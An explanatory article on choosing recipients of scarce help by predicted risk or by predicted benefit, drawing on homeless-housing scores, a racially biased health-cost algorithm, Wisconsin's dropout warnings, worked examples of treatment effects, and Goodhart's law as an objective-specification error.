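# Targeting by Predicted Risk or by Predicted Benefit: When an AI System Optimizes the Wrong Objective

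## Two rules for choosing who gets help

Risk-based targeting and benefit-based targeting are two ways of deciding who gets help when there isn't enough for everyone. Under risk-based targeting, an agency, hospital or company predicts how badly each person will fare without help and starts with those whose outlook is worst. Under benefit-based targeting, it estimates how much the help would improve each person's outcome and starts with those it would help most. Machine-learning models can produce either ranking. The rankings can differ because a person with a bleak outlook may gain little from the help on offer, while a person with a middling outlook may gain a lot.

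### A score for scarce housing

Homeless services in the United States are a well-documented example of ranking by risk. Since 2012, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required communities that take its funding to standardize their assessments and put the most vulnerable people first, according to the University of Southern California (USC, 2023). Many communities met the requirement with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which the consulting firm OrgCode and Community Solutions released in 2013. By 2015, communities in at least 39 states were using it (Moses and Oliva, 2022, *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*).

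The second version for single adults, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015), takes an interviewer about seven minutes and yields a total of up to 17 points. A person gets one point for being 60 or older, one for a full year of homelessness, and one for four or more contacts in six months with emergency rooms, ambulances, crisis services, police or jails. Someone who scores for physical illness, substance use and mental illness gets an extra point. A total of 0 to 3 means no housing help. A score of 4 to 7 leads to an assessment for rapid re-housing (short-term help with rent), and 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent supportive housing (a lasting home with services attached). Vox (2024) describes the total as a measure of a person's risk of severe outcomes, such as a mental health crisis, jail or death on the streets.

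OrgCode intended the score as an initial screen before a fuller assessment, but in practice it often determined the decision. Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) examined records from 16 communities, which appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when matching people to housing. OrgCode began phasing the tool out in December 2020. It complained that communities used the score to make decisions it was only meant to inform, and conceded that it had never designed the questions with racial or gender equity in mind. The score also had a mixed record as a forecast. Moses and Oliva cite one study in which the youth version predicted returns to homelessness and another, of adults, that found the opposite.

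Even if the forecast had been excellent, the points would still count hardships, and no item measures how much housing would help. Interviewers do ask whether drinking or drug use will make it difficult to stay housed. A "yes" might mean that an ordinary placement would help this person less than most, or that a placement with services would help far more. Either way, the answer adds at most one point, or two for someone who also scores for physical and mental illness. The VI-SPDAT is simple arithmetic, but an agency that replaces it with a machine-learned risk score and keeps the same queue still isn't measuring how much housing would help each person.

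### Potential outcomes, risk and benefit

Let X be what the agency knows about a person, such as age or medical history. Let Y be the outcome it cares about, coded so that higher is better. Here, Y is 1 if the person is housed a year from now and 0 if not. Each person has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1) is what would happen with the intervention, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. Only one of them can be observed. Once a person moves into supportive housing, nobody can observe how that person would have fared without it.

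*Baseline risk* is the chance of the bad outcome without the intervention, among people with characteristics x:

r(x) = 1 − E[Y(0) | X = x]

Here E[ · | X = x] means the average over everyone who shares those characteristics. For an amount such as income, subtracting from 1 has no natural meaning, so we use the negative of the expected outcome instead. A higher number still means a worse outlook.

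*Benefit* is the average difference the intervention makes for the same people:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Statisticians call τ(x) the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. It is the average gain among people whose records look identical, though any two of them may gain quite different amounts.

A *targeting rule*, π(x), turns what the agency knows into a decision, 1 for those who get the intervention and 0 for those who do not. The *budget* is the share of people whom the agency can serve. Comparisons between rules make sense only at the same budget, since otherwise one rule could come out ahead merely by spending more. The two rules are then:

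- Risk-based targeting: π(x) = 1 if r(x) > t
- Benefit-based targeting: π(x) = 1 if τ(x) > s

The budget sets the cut-offs t and s. If it covers a quarter of the people, s is the level of benefit that only a quarter of them exceed, and a lottery can break any ties. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) compare the same two rules in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* and remark that targeting on baseline risk considers only "one half of the story". This is literally true of the formulas, since r(x) contains only one of the two potential outcomes, Y(0), while τ(x) contains both.

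### Why the second rule maximizes the average outcome

Under any targeting rule, a person's outcome is Y(0), plus the difference Y(1) − Y(0) if the rule selects that person. Averaging over everyone gives the rule's *policy value*:

E[Y(π)] = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) τ(X)]

The first term is the average outcome if nobody gets help. It is the same under every rule and is the only term that includes baseline risk. The second term adds up the benefit to the people selected. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, use this decomposition to compare rules. When two rules have the same budget, their outcomes can differ only because of the average benefit among the people treated.

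So the best rule gives the available places to the people with the largest values of τ(x). If another rule gives a place to someone with an expected gain of 4 percentage points and passes over someone with an expected gain of 10, moving the place to the second person adds 6 points to the total expected gain without using more of the budget. Repeating such swaps until none remains produces a cut-off on τ(x). If the budget is large enough to reach people whom the intervention would harm, the best rule leaves those places empty.

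The argument depends on the assumption that everyone costs the same to treat. Sun, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, build on the classic problem of packing a knapsack with the most valuable load it can carry. They prove that when costs differ, the best rule ranks people by expected benefit divided by expected cost. When costs are equal, this gives the same ranking as τ(x). In their illustration, intensive care raises one type of patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but takes 20 days, and raises another type's by 5 points in 5 days. A hundred beds would save half a life per day if reserved for the first type and one life per day if reserved for the second.

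The proof also assumes that the agency knows the true τ(x), but in practice an agency has only an estimate, which may be poor. It further assumes that a unit of improvement counts the same for everybody, which an agency may reject as unfair.

### A worked example

Take 400 people in four groups of 100. The figures are invented, and the agency knows all of them exactly.

| Group | Baseline risk | Risk with the intervention | Benefit (points) |
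|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| C | 30% | 21% | 9 |
| D | 10% | 9% | 1 |

Without any intervention, 80 + 50 + 30 + 10 = 170 people have a bad outcome. The agency has 100 places, enough for 25 percent of the people. Risk-based targeting gives all the places to group A, where bad outcomes fall from 80 to 76, so it averts 4. A lottery gives about 25 places to each group and averts (4 + 10 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 6 on average. Benefit-based targeting gives all the places to group B, where bad outcomes fall from 50 to 40, so it averts 10.

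Ranking by risk therefore does worse here than drawing names from a hat, and prediction error has nothing to do with it, because every risk in the table is exactly right. The size of the loss depends on how scarce the places are:

| Places | Averted, risk-based | Averted, lottery (average) | Averted, benefit-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 200 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| 300 | 23 | 18 | 23 |
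| 400 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With 200 places, risk-based targeting also reaches group B and now does better than the lottery. With 300, both rules leave out only group D, so they do equally well. An agency can therefore rank people in the wrong order without any loss, as long as the errors don't move anyone across the cut-off.

If this agency wants to avert as many bad outcomes as it can, its risk ranking contains an *objective specification error*, meaning that the system optimizes a quantity that differs from what its operators want. The ranking has no error if the agency wants to serve the people in the worst position, even when doing so results in six more bad outcomes elsewhere.

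### Where agencies rank by risk, and why

Risk-based targeting is also common outside housing. Schools use early-warning systems, such as Wisconsin's, to flag students who are likely to drop out. Health systems and insurers choose patients for care management programs, which provide extra support, by using predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Aid organizations direct humanitarian assistance to the households a model predicts are poorest.

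Targeting by risk is appealing largely because an agency can train a risk model on records it already holds. Records from before a program began contain Y(0) for everyone, since nobody had yet received the program. To estimate τ(x), the agency needs data on comparable people with and without the intervention, ideally from a randomized trial. Sharma and Wilder note that trials are often too slow or costly, or seem unethical to the officials who would have to run them.

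Estimating benefit is risky when the records cover people who ended up with the intervention for reasons of their own. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) compares, on one dataset, naive estimates that ignore this selection with estimates that correct for it. The two sets agreed closely about how well off people would be without treatment, with a correlation of 0.878, but were essentially uncorrelated on who would gain from treatment, at 0.003. Allocations based on the two sets differed for about a quarter of the individuals. This is a single application, but it illustrates why an analyst with imperfect records may trust a risk score but not an estimate of benefit.

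Ranking by risk also fits common ideas of need. Moses and Oliva defend it for housing by arguing that a person who could resolve their homelessness within a week should not come ahead of one who may die without assistance. But if housing would prevent the death, ranking by benefit would also put the second person first, because the first would soon be housed anyway. People who talk about need often fail to distinguish risk from benefit in this way. The hard cases are people like those in group A, who are in great danger that the available help barely reduces.

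Officials may also believe that those with the worst prognosis have the most room to improve, which is sometimes true. Haushofer (2022), writing about aid to poor households, concludes that an agency can safely look at deprivation alone only when the effects of aid are similar in size for everyone. With small business loans, for instance, the very poorest sometimes lack the skills or circumstances to invest the money well, which may be part of why they are poor.

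### A short history of the distinction

In medicine, a well-known account of treating by risk comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. In 1985 he contrasted a "high-risk" strategy, which finds and protects the most susceptible individuals, with a "population" strategy, which shifts risk factors for everyone. Rose recognized the weaknesses of the high-risk strategy, but he listed the efficient use of limited services among its advantages, reasoning that benefit is likely to be greatest where need is greatest. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, rejects that inference as a general rule and proposes a third strategy, which selects patients by their estimated response to treatment.

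Economists instead started with the effects of treatment. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, considered a planner who must assign treatments using data from a randomized experiment. If the planner knew how everyone responds, they would choose the best treatment for each combination of observed characteristics. With only a sample, however, finer distinctions leave fewer people in each group. Manski derived sample sizes beyond which using more characteristics is sure to be preferable under minimax regret, which judges a rule by its largest possible shortfall from the ideal rule. Bhattacharya and Dupas (2008), in *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment under Budget Constraints*, added a limit on the share of people treated. Using an experiment with subsidies for anti-malaria bed nets in western Kenya, they estimated that allocating by wealth,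 presence of children and bank account ownership would raise use of the subsidy by about 9 percentage points over allocation by wealth alone, and by 17 over random allocation.

Machine learning then made prediction more prominent. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued that many decisions, like whether to carry an umbrella, need a good forecast but no estimate of cause and effect. Their main case was hip and knee replacement, which is futile for a patient who dies soon after the operation. They considered whether the patients at highest risk of death might also gain the most from surgery, and found that indicators of likely benefit, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. Their list of further prediction problems includes a single line on finding the highest-risk youth for targeted interventions,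 with no comparable check on whether an intervention would help those young people most.

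## What a risk model learns and why accuracy does not repair it

To build a risk model, an agency takes old records, picks one column as the outcome to predict (the *label*), and fits a model that predicts the label from the other columns. It checks the predictions against records it held back, then sets a cut-off and helps the people whose predicted risk is above it. The check measures only how well the predictions match the label. An objective specification error can enter in four ways that the check does not cover. The label may measure the wrong thing, or it may already include the effects of past help. Even a correct label describes how people fare rather than how much their outcomes would change with help. The cut-off also creates a policy that nobody has tried.

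### The label stands for the wrong thing

Care management programs give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, and US health systems use commercial algorithms to find candidates. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, using its inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrollment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

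The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of predicted risk, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues trace to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore ranked Black patients lower than their health needs warranted. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off for automatic enrollment with sicker Black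 patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatic enrollees from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three models on the same data in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 percent:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
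|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own label best and the others tolerably well, so a developer comparing accuracy would see little to worry about, but the last column nearly doubles. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

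That repair moved the score from predicting cost towards predicting sickness, which still isn't the same as predicting benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues write that finding the patients who would gain most is a causal problem, and that health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. Their study did not test that assumption. There was a practical reason to use cost as the label. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals collect much of their data for billing, so cost is what they have.

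### The label contains past help

Suppose the agency does have the right outcome. If it trains on recent records, some of the people in them got help. Let e(x) be the share of people with characteristics x who did. If staff chose among similar people more or less at random, the average recorded outcome is:

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y(0) | X = x] + e(x) τ(x)

A model trained on the pooled records learns the left-hand side, which differs from the outcome without help by e(x) τ(x), so people look safest where past staff helped many of them and helped them a lot. In an invented example, one group's risk is 50 percent without help and 20 percent with it. If caseworkers reached nine in ten of its members, the group's recorded risk is 23 percent. A second group that never got help and has a risk of 30 percent now ranks higher. If the agency moves its help to the second group, the first group's risk climbs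 back to 50 percent.

The pooled forecast is the right one when the old help will continue regardless and the agency is handing out something extra, because "without the intervention" then means with the old help in place. It becomes unreliable when the mix of services changes, or when the records reflect the same help that the agency is now rationing. Liu and colleagues find that targeting on E[Y | X] is nevertheless more common than modeling past decisions explicitly. They also describe an error in the opposite direction, in which pretrial risk tools that ignore recent bail reforms and new support services can overestimate how risky defendants are today. Koepke and Robinson (2018) call these overestimates "zombie predictions."

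*Counterfactual risk prediction* addresses this by forecasting the outcome under a stated decision, such as "no intervention". The simplest version trains only on people who went without help. It recovers E[Y(0) | X] if every kind of person sometimes went without help, and if staff did not choose whom to help based on factors that affect the outcome but are missing from the records. The second condition often fails, a problem statisticians call *confounding*. If a caseworker gave places to applicants who seemed especially fragile in the interview, those left without were less fragile than their files suggest, and the model will understate the risk.

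### A perfect forecast is still a level

Now grant the agency both repairs. It has the right outcome and the records of n people, none of whom got the intervention, so every recorded outcome is Y(0). A standard way to train a model is to choose the function f with the smallest average squared error:

L(f) = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ(0) − f(Xᵢ))²

As n grows, this approaches:

E[(Y(0) − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y(0) | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y(0) | X])²]

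The first term on the right is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records, and no choice of f reduces it. The second reaches zero when f(x) equals E[Y(0) | X = x], which for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 minus the baseline risk. Neither term includes Y(1), and other common losses, such as the log loss, also omit it because they compare a prediction only with the recorded outcome.

Changing one figure in the earlier four-group example, so that the intervention lowers group A's risk by 40 points instead of 4, does not change the records from before the program. The loss, the fitted model and its accuracy on any test set also stay the same. But with 100 places, ranking by risk goes from doing worse than a lottery to being the best possible rule.

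More data and better models bring f closer to E[Y(0) | X], and more columns let the model separate people more finely by how they would fare without help. Whether this also brings the ranking closer to a ranking by benefit depends on how risk and benefit are related, and records without Y(1) contain no information about that. Greater accuracy can even make targeting worse. A risk model with no predictive power ranks people at random, so in the original version it would do better than a perfect risk model.

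### The cut-off creates a new policy

To act on a risk score, an agency has to choose a threshold, and it often does so for administrative reasons. Wisconsin's education department set the threshold for its dropout warnings to balance the number of students in each risk category. The threshold and the way the agency treats people on each side of it make up a new policy. Validation on old records can't show what that policy will do, because the outcomes in those records occurred under the old one.

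van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical case in which a hospital wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumor growth and reserves the therapy for patients with the best outlook, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from exactly the patients whom it was helping.

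The usual accuracy check would not catch this. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the predicted outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting half, so random guessing gets 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have slow tumors and 60 percent of them survive six months with or without therapy. Of those with fast tumors, 40 percent survive with therapy and 20 percent without. When everyone got the therapy, the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast tumors go without therapy and die more often, which raises the AUC to about 0.71 while average survival falls from 50 to 40 percent.

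Programs that help the people at highest risk usually produce the opposite pattern. If nobody got help before and the help works, some predicted bad outcomes don't happen and the AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital watching only accuracy might then withdraw a policy that was saving people. A model is well calibrated if, among the people it scores at 30 percent, 30 percent have the outcome. The researchers also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Their simulations suggest that self-fulfilling harm doesn't require extreme treatment effects, or effects that differ much between patients.

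Self-fulfilling predictions can also feed back into the training data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent. Stem-cell transplant patients fall below this threshold, their survival worsens because they no longer get ECMO, and later improvements in the technology go unnoticed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and hospitals would need to record which decisions the predictions influenced.

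### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8 to predict whether the student will finish high school on time, and it sorts students into low, moderate and high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students. The forecasts were good, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and under 70 percent of the high-risk group.

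To see whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These students are nearly alike except for their risk label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would show the label's effect. Being labeled high rather than moderate risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

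One explanation is that the warnings work but the sample is too small to show it. Only 1,888 students were close enough to the upper cut-off to be included in the estimate, and the interval includes both a large gain and no gain. A 5-point gain would matter, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Another explanation is that schools didn't know what to do with a warning, or had nothing to offer. Perdomo and colleagues find this plausible and cite a randomized trial of early warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, other measured outcomes hadn't changed, and schools had struggled to put the systems into practice.

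Districts not using the system is a weaker explanation, because about two-thirds of them log on each year and the analysis had already excluded those that didn't. The label itself might also do some harm. A former Milwaukee student quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) said that calling children high risk means "you're not even giving them a chance". The estimate would include any such discouragement, which would offset whatever good the extra help did.

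The last possibility is that schools offered help to students who would gain little from it, while others would have gained more. The study is compatible with this but can't establish it. It measures the effect of a label on students near two cut-offs, which is little evidence about students far from them, and the researchers found no clear differences between the subgroups they checked. Prediction can be part of a program that works. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising protocol raised graduation by 7 points. The protocol combined data with advising, so the gain can't be attributed to the forecasts alone.

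Perdomo and colleagues also tested how much the individual forecasts add. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then used each to pick the 11 percent of students at highest risk. The full model was better at finding future dropouts: 61 percent of the students it picked graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the other model. But if help adds 5 points to the chances of any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, both groups gain the same amount and the extra accuracy adds no benefit. The students picked by school and district also had better attendance and test scores. The researchers suggest that these students might respond better to help because they are closer to graduating, in which case the less accurate ranking would do more good. This is speculation, since nobody measured benefit in either group.

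### Reward misspecification and Goodhart's law

AI safety researchers call errors in specifying an objective *reward misspecification*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Goodhart's law as amplifying such errors. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy diverges from a goal. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy values also selects for noise. In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In the *causal* variant, the decision-maker's action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The paper's example is a developer who relies on a wind-speed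 model to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. In the *adversarial* variant, other people with different goals exploit the proxy.

The causal variant seems the natural name for confusing risk with benefit, and some definitions are broad enough to include it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it as a non-causal relationship between proxy and goal, in which intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores chatbot answers and has learned to favor long ones, because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

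Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, though, an agency that only selects people by risk has not yet changed anything, and they class causal mistakes in selection as regressional or extremal. The worked example is extremal because benefit rises with risk from group D up to group B, then drops in group A, where all of a small budget would go. The causal variant describes what happens after selection, when treating or refusing people changes how their characteristics relate to their outcomes, as happened with the radiotherapy patients.

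*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by extreme amounts. A risk ranking that does worse than a lottery resembles the strong form.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) shows in a simple example that the way a system gathers its data can affect whether it mistakes a correlate of its goal for a cause. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from decisions made under a different policy, made this mistake, while an on-policy algorithm, which learns from the results of its own current decisions, did not. An agency that trains a system on old records is learning off-policy.

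### Is the model sound and only its use wrong?

A developer could reply that nothing is wrong with the model because it forecasts dropout well, and that a school misuses it by handing out tutoring on that basis. OrgCode made a similar complaint about how communities used its housing score.

The reply fails for the first two errors. A cost forecast that a vendor presents as a measure of health need estimates the wrong quantity no matter how it is used, and so does a pooled forecast that an agency takes for baseline risk. For the other two errors, the reply is right that the fault lies in how the forecast is used. A perfect forecast of Y(0) would work well for estimating next year's caseload, and becomes the wrong objective only when someone uses it to decide whom an intervention would help most.

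But developers often build these models with the decision in mind. The health-cost algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients for a program. People who review the score before the decision may not correct it much. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors helped decide who enrolled, and 19.2 percent of enrolled patients were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

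Some critics reject the separation between a model and its use. Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that "predictive optimization", the practice of deciding what happens to people by optimizing predictions about them, lacks legitimacy in consequential domains. Barabas and colleagues (2018) argue that forecasting reoffending neither reduces it nor helps anyone understand its causes. Liu and colleagues, who cite both, accept that an institution may have good reasons to target on baseline risk, but ask it to treat the introduction of a model as a change of policy. They say the same applies whether the predictions come from classical machine learning or generative AI. If an agency asks a language model to rank applicants by vulnerability, the instruction introduces the confusion between a person's level of risk and the difference an intervention would make, even if nobody trained the model on a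 risk label.

If the problem lies in how a risk model is used, that use needs to be tested. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Such a trial measures whether using the model makes patients better off, which even an excellent AUC does not guarantee.

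## When ranking by risk and ranking by benefit agree

An agency that ranks people by risk makes an assumption about how benefit varies with risk. Ranking by benefit gives the same order if benefit depends only on baseline risk and always rises with it. How plausible that is depends on what the intervention does.

### How benefit can vary with baseline risk

The most favorable case is an intervention that removes the same fraction, k, of everyone's risk. A vaccine that prevents a fifth of infections in every group would be an example. Then:

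τ(x) = k · r(x)

The people at highest risk also have the most to gain, so the agency can rank them correctly without knowing k. It needs k only to judge whether the program is worth its cost.

If the intervention instead lowers everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points, no ranking does better than a lottery, because every rule with the same budget averts the same number of bad outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, this pattern can't extend to very low risks, because the benefit τ(x) can't exceed the risk without the intervention, r(x). Someone with a 2 percent risk can't gain 5 points. A risk ranking is therefore right to put people with almost no risk near the bottom, but high risk doesn't guarantee a large benefit.

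Many statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes assume that the intervention shifts everyone's *log-odds* by the same amount, β. If p is the chance of a good outcome without the intervention, the log-odds are logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50 percent. The chance with the intervention, p₁, then satisfies:

logit(p₁) = logit(p) + β

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) uses this model for reminders to college students to renew their financial aid applications. The model can describe a choice in which a student files if doing so seems worth the hassle, and a reminder makes filing seem a little more worthwhile. The reminder changes the decision only for students who were already close to filing, so the benefit, p₁ − p, is small for people who are almost certain to file or not to file, and largest in between.

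Benefit peaks at logit(p) = −β/2 because of the shape of the logistic curve, which converts log-odds into probabilities. Benefit grows with a person's starting log-odds as long as the curve is steeper at the end of the shift than at the start. The curve is steepest at zero and symmetric around it, so the two slopes are equal when the shift starts at −β/2 and ends at β/2.

For a sense of scale, a shift of β = 0.267 turns a 37 percent chance into 43.4 percent, roughly the average effect of the reminders in 2017. The largest benefit then goes to people who start at 46.7 percent and end at 53.3. The table compares this shift with an intervention that removes a tenth of everyone's risk:

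| Chance of a good outcome without help | Baseline risk | Benefit, same log-odds shift (points) | Benefit, same fraction of risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 47% | 53% | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 95% | 1.4 | 9.5 |

With a constant log-odds shift, whether the rankings agree depends on the risks of the people being ranked. If nearly everyone's risk is below one half, benefit rises with risk and the rankings agree. This is common in medicine, where many bad outcomes are rare and researchers traditionally assume constant relative effects. If nearly everyone's risk is above one half, the rankings are reversed. Suppose instead that risks range evenly from 0 to 100 percent, β is 0.267, and there are places for 20 percent of the people. The average benefit per place is then about 2.6 percentage points under risk-based targeting, 4.4 under a lottery and 6.6 under benefit-based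 targeting.

A treatment's relative effect may change with risk. Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2022) mention in *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk* that vitamin A does relatively more for infants at lower risk of a chronic lung disease, while metformin does relatively more for prediabetic patients at higher risk. If the relative effect shrinks as risk rises, the two rankings can still agree. Removing 30 percent of a 10 percent risk lowers it by 3 percentage points, while removing 15 percent of a 40 percent risk lowers it by 6. The order reverses only when the fraction removed shrinks by a larger factor than the risk grows.

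Side effects that are equally likely for everyone also don't change the ranking, since they subtract the same amount from each person's benefit. But they can turn a small benefit into a net loss for people at low risk, which affects how far down the list an agency should go.

Rekkas and colleagues also simulated trials in which the treatment effect varied non-monotonically with risk. They scored models on how well the predictions distinguished patients who would benefit more from those who would benefit less, where guessing would score 0.5. A model that assumed a constant odds ratio, and so ranked most patients as a risk score would, scored 0.500, while one that let the effect change with risk scored 0.528. Even the better score is low, partly because each patient's outcome depends so much on chance.

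Risk-based targeting does worst when the people at highest risk can't use the help offered, like group A in the earlier four-group example. In the student-aid trial, for example, reminding the students least likely to file did worse than reminding students chosen at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak nudge works best on people who are already close to acting. A more intensive intervention, such as sitting down with a student to fill in the form, might work best on different students.

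Few studies plot benefit against baseline risk for more than one program. Sharma and Wilder did so for five randomized trials: capital grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee. In most of them the estimated benefit rose with risk, but for job training it barely changed. The confidence intervals were wide in all five trials, and very little of the upward trend was statistically significant. These results modestly support the belief that worse-off people gain more. They suggest that ranking by risk will usually do better than a lottery, but they don't show by how much.

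Benefit also varies among people with the same risk. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of gaps in mathematics and the other because of long hours at a job, and tutoring will mainly help the first. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) sets out conditions under which a score that does not estimate effects still ranks people correctly by effect. It assumes that a hidden trait, amenability, determines how strongly people respond. The ranking is correct if the agency's information about people is related to both the score and the effect only through amenability, and if the score always rises with amenability. Baseline risk is unlikely to meet these conditions when the intervention addresses only some causes of the bad outcome.

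### A yardstick for comparing the two rankings

In practice, benefit is probably only loosely related to risk. A simple calculation illustrates how loose the relationship can be before ranking by risk stops being worthwhile. It assumes that benefit and the ranking score have a joint normal distribution, so each follows a bell curve and average benefit changes linearly with the score.

Let benefit have mean μ and standard deviation σ across the population, and let ρ be its correlation with baseline risk. People whose risk is z standard deviations above average then have an expected benefit of μ + ρσz. If the agency treats the riskiest share b, the average z among them is a number λ(b), which equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by b. It depends only on the budget. The average benefit per place is:

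- Lottery: μ
- Risk-based targeting: μ + ρσλ(b)
- Benefit-based targeting with perfect knowledge: μ + σλ(b)

So at any budget, the gain over a lottery from targeting by risk is ρ times the gain from targeting by true benefit. The same reasoning applies to an imperfect estimate of benefit. If the estimate's correlation with true benefit is r (a single number, unlike the risk function r(x)), targeting by it achieves r times the gain from targeting by true benefit. The estimate therefore does better than the risk ranking only if r exceeds ρ.

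Suppose 10,000 people apply for 2,000 places, and the benefit has a mean of 5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 4. The budget is then 20 percent, so λ(b) is 1.40.

| Ranking | Correlation with true benefit | Average benefit per place (points) | Bad outcomes averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit | 1.0 | 10.6 | 212 |
| Good estimate of benefit | 0.7 | 8.9 | 178 |
| Baseline risk | 0.5 | 7.8 | 156 |
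| Poor estimate of benefit | 0.3 | 6.7 | 134 |
| Lottery | 0.0 | 5.0 | 100 |

An agency that replaced its risk score with the poor estimate would avert 22 fewer bad outcomes, even though benefit is the theoretically correct target. But an estimate can be quite inaccurate and still do as well as the risk score. If it equals true benefit plus independent random error, r falls to 0.5 only when the standard deviation of the error reaches about 7 points, 1.7 times the spread of true benefit.

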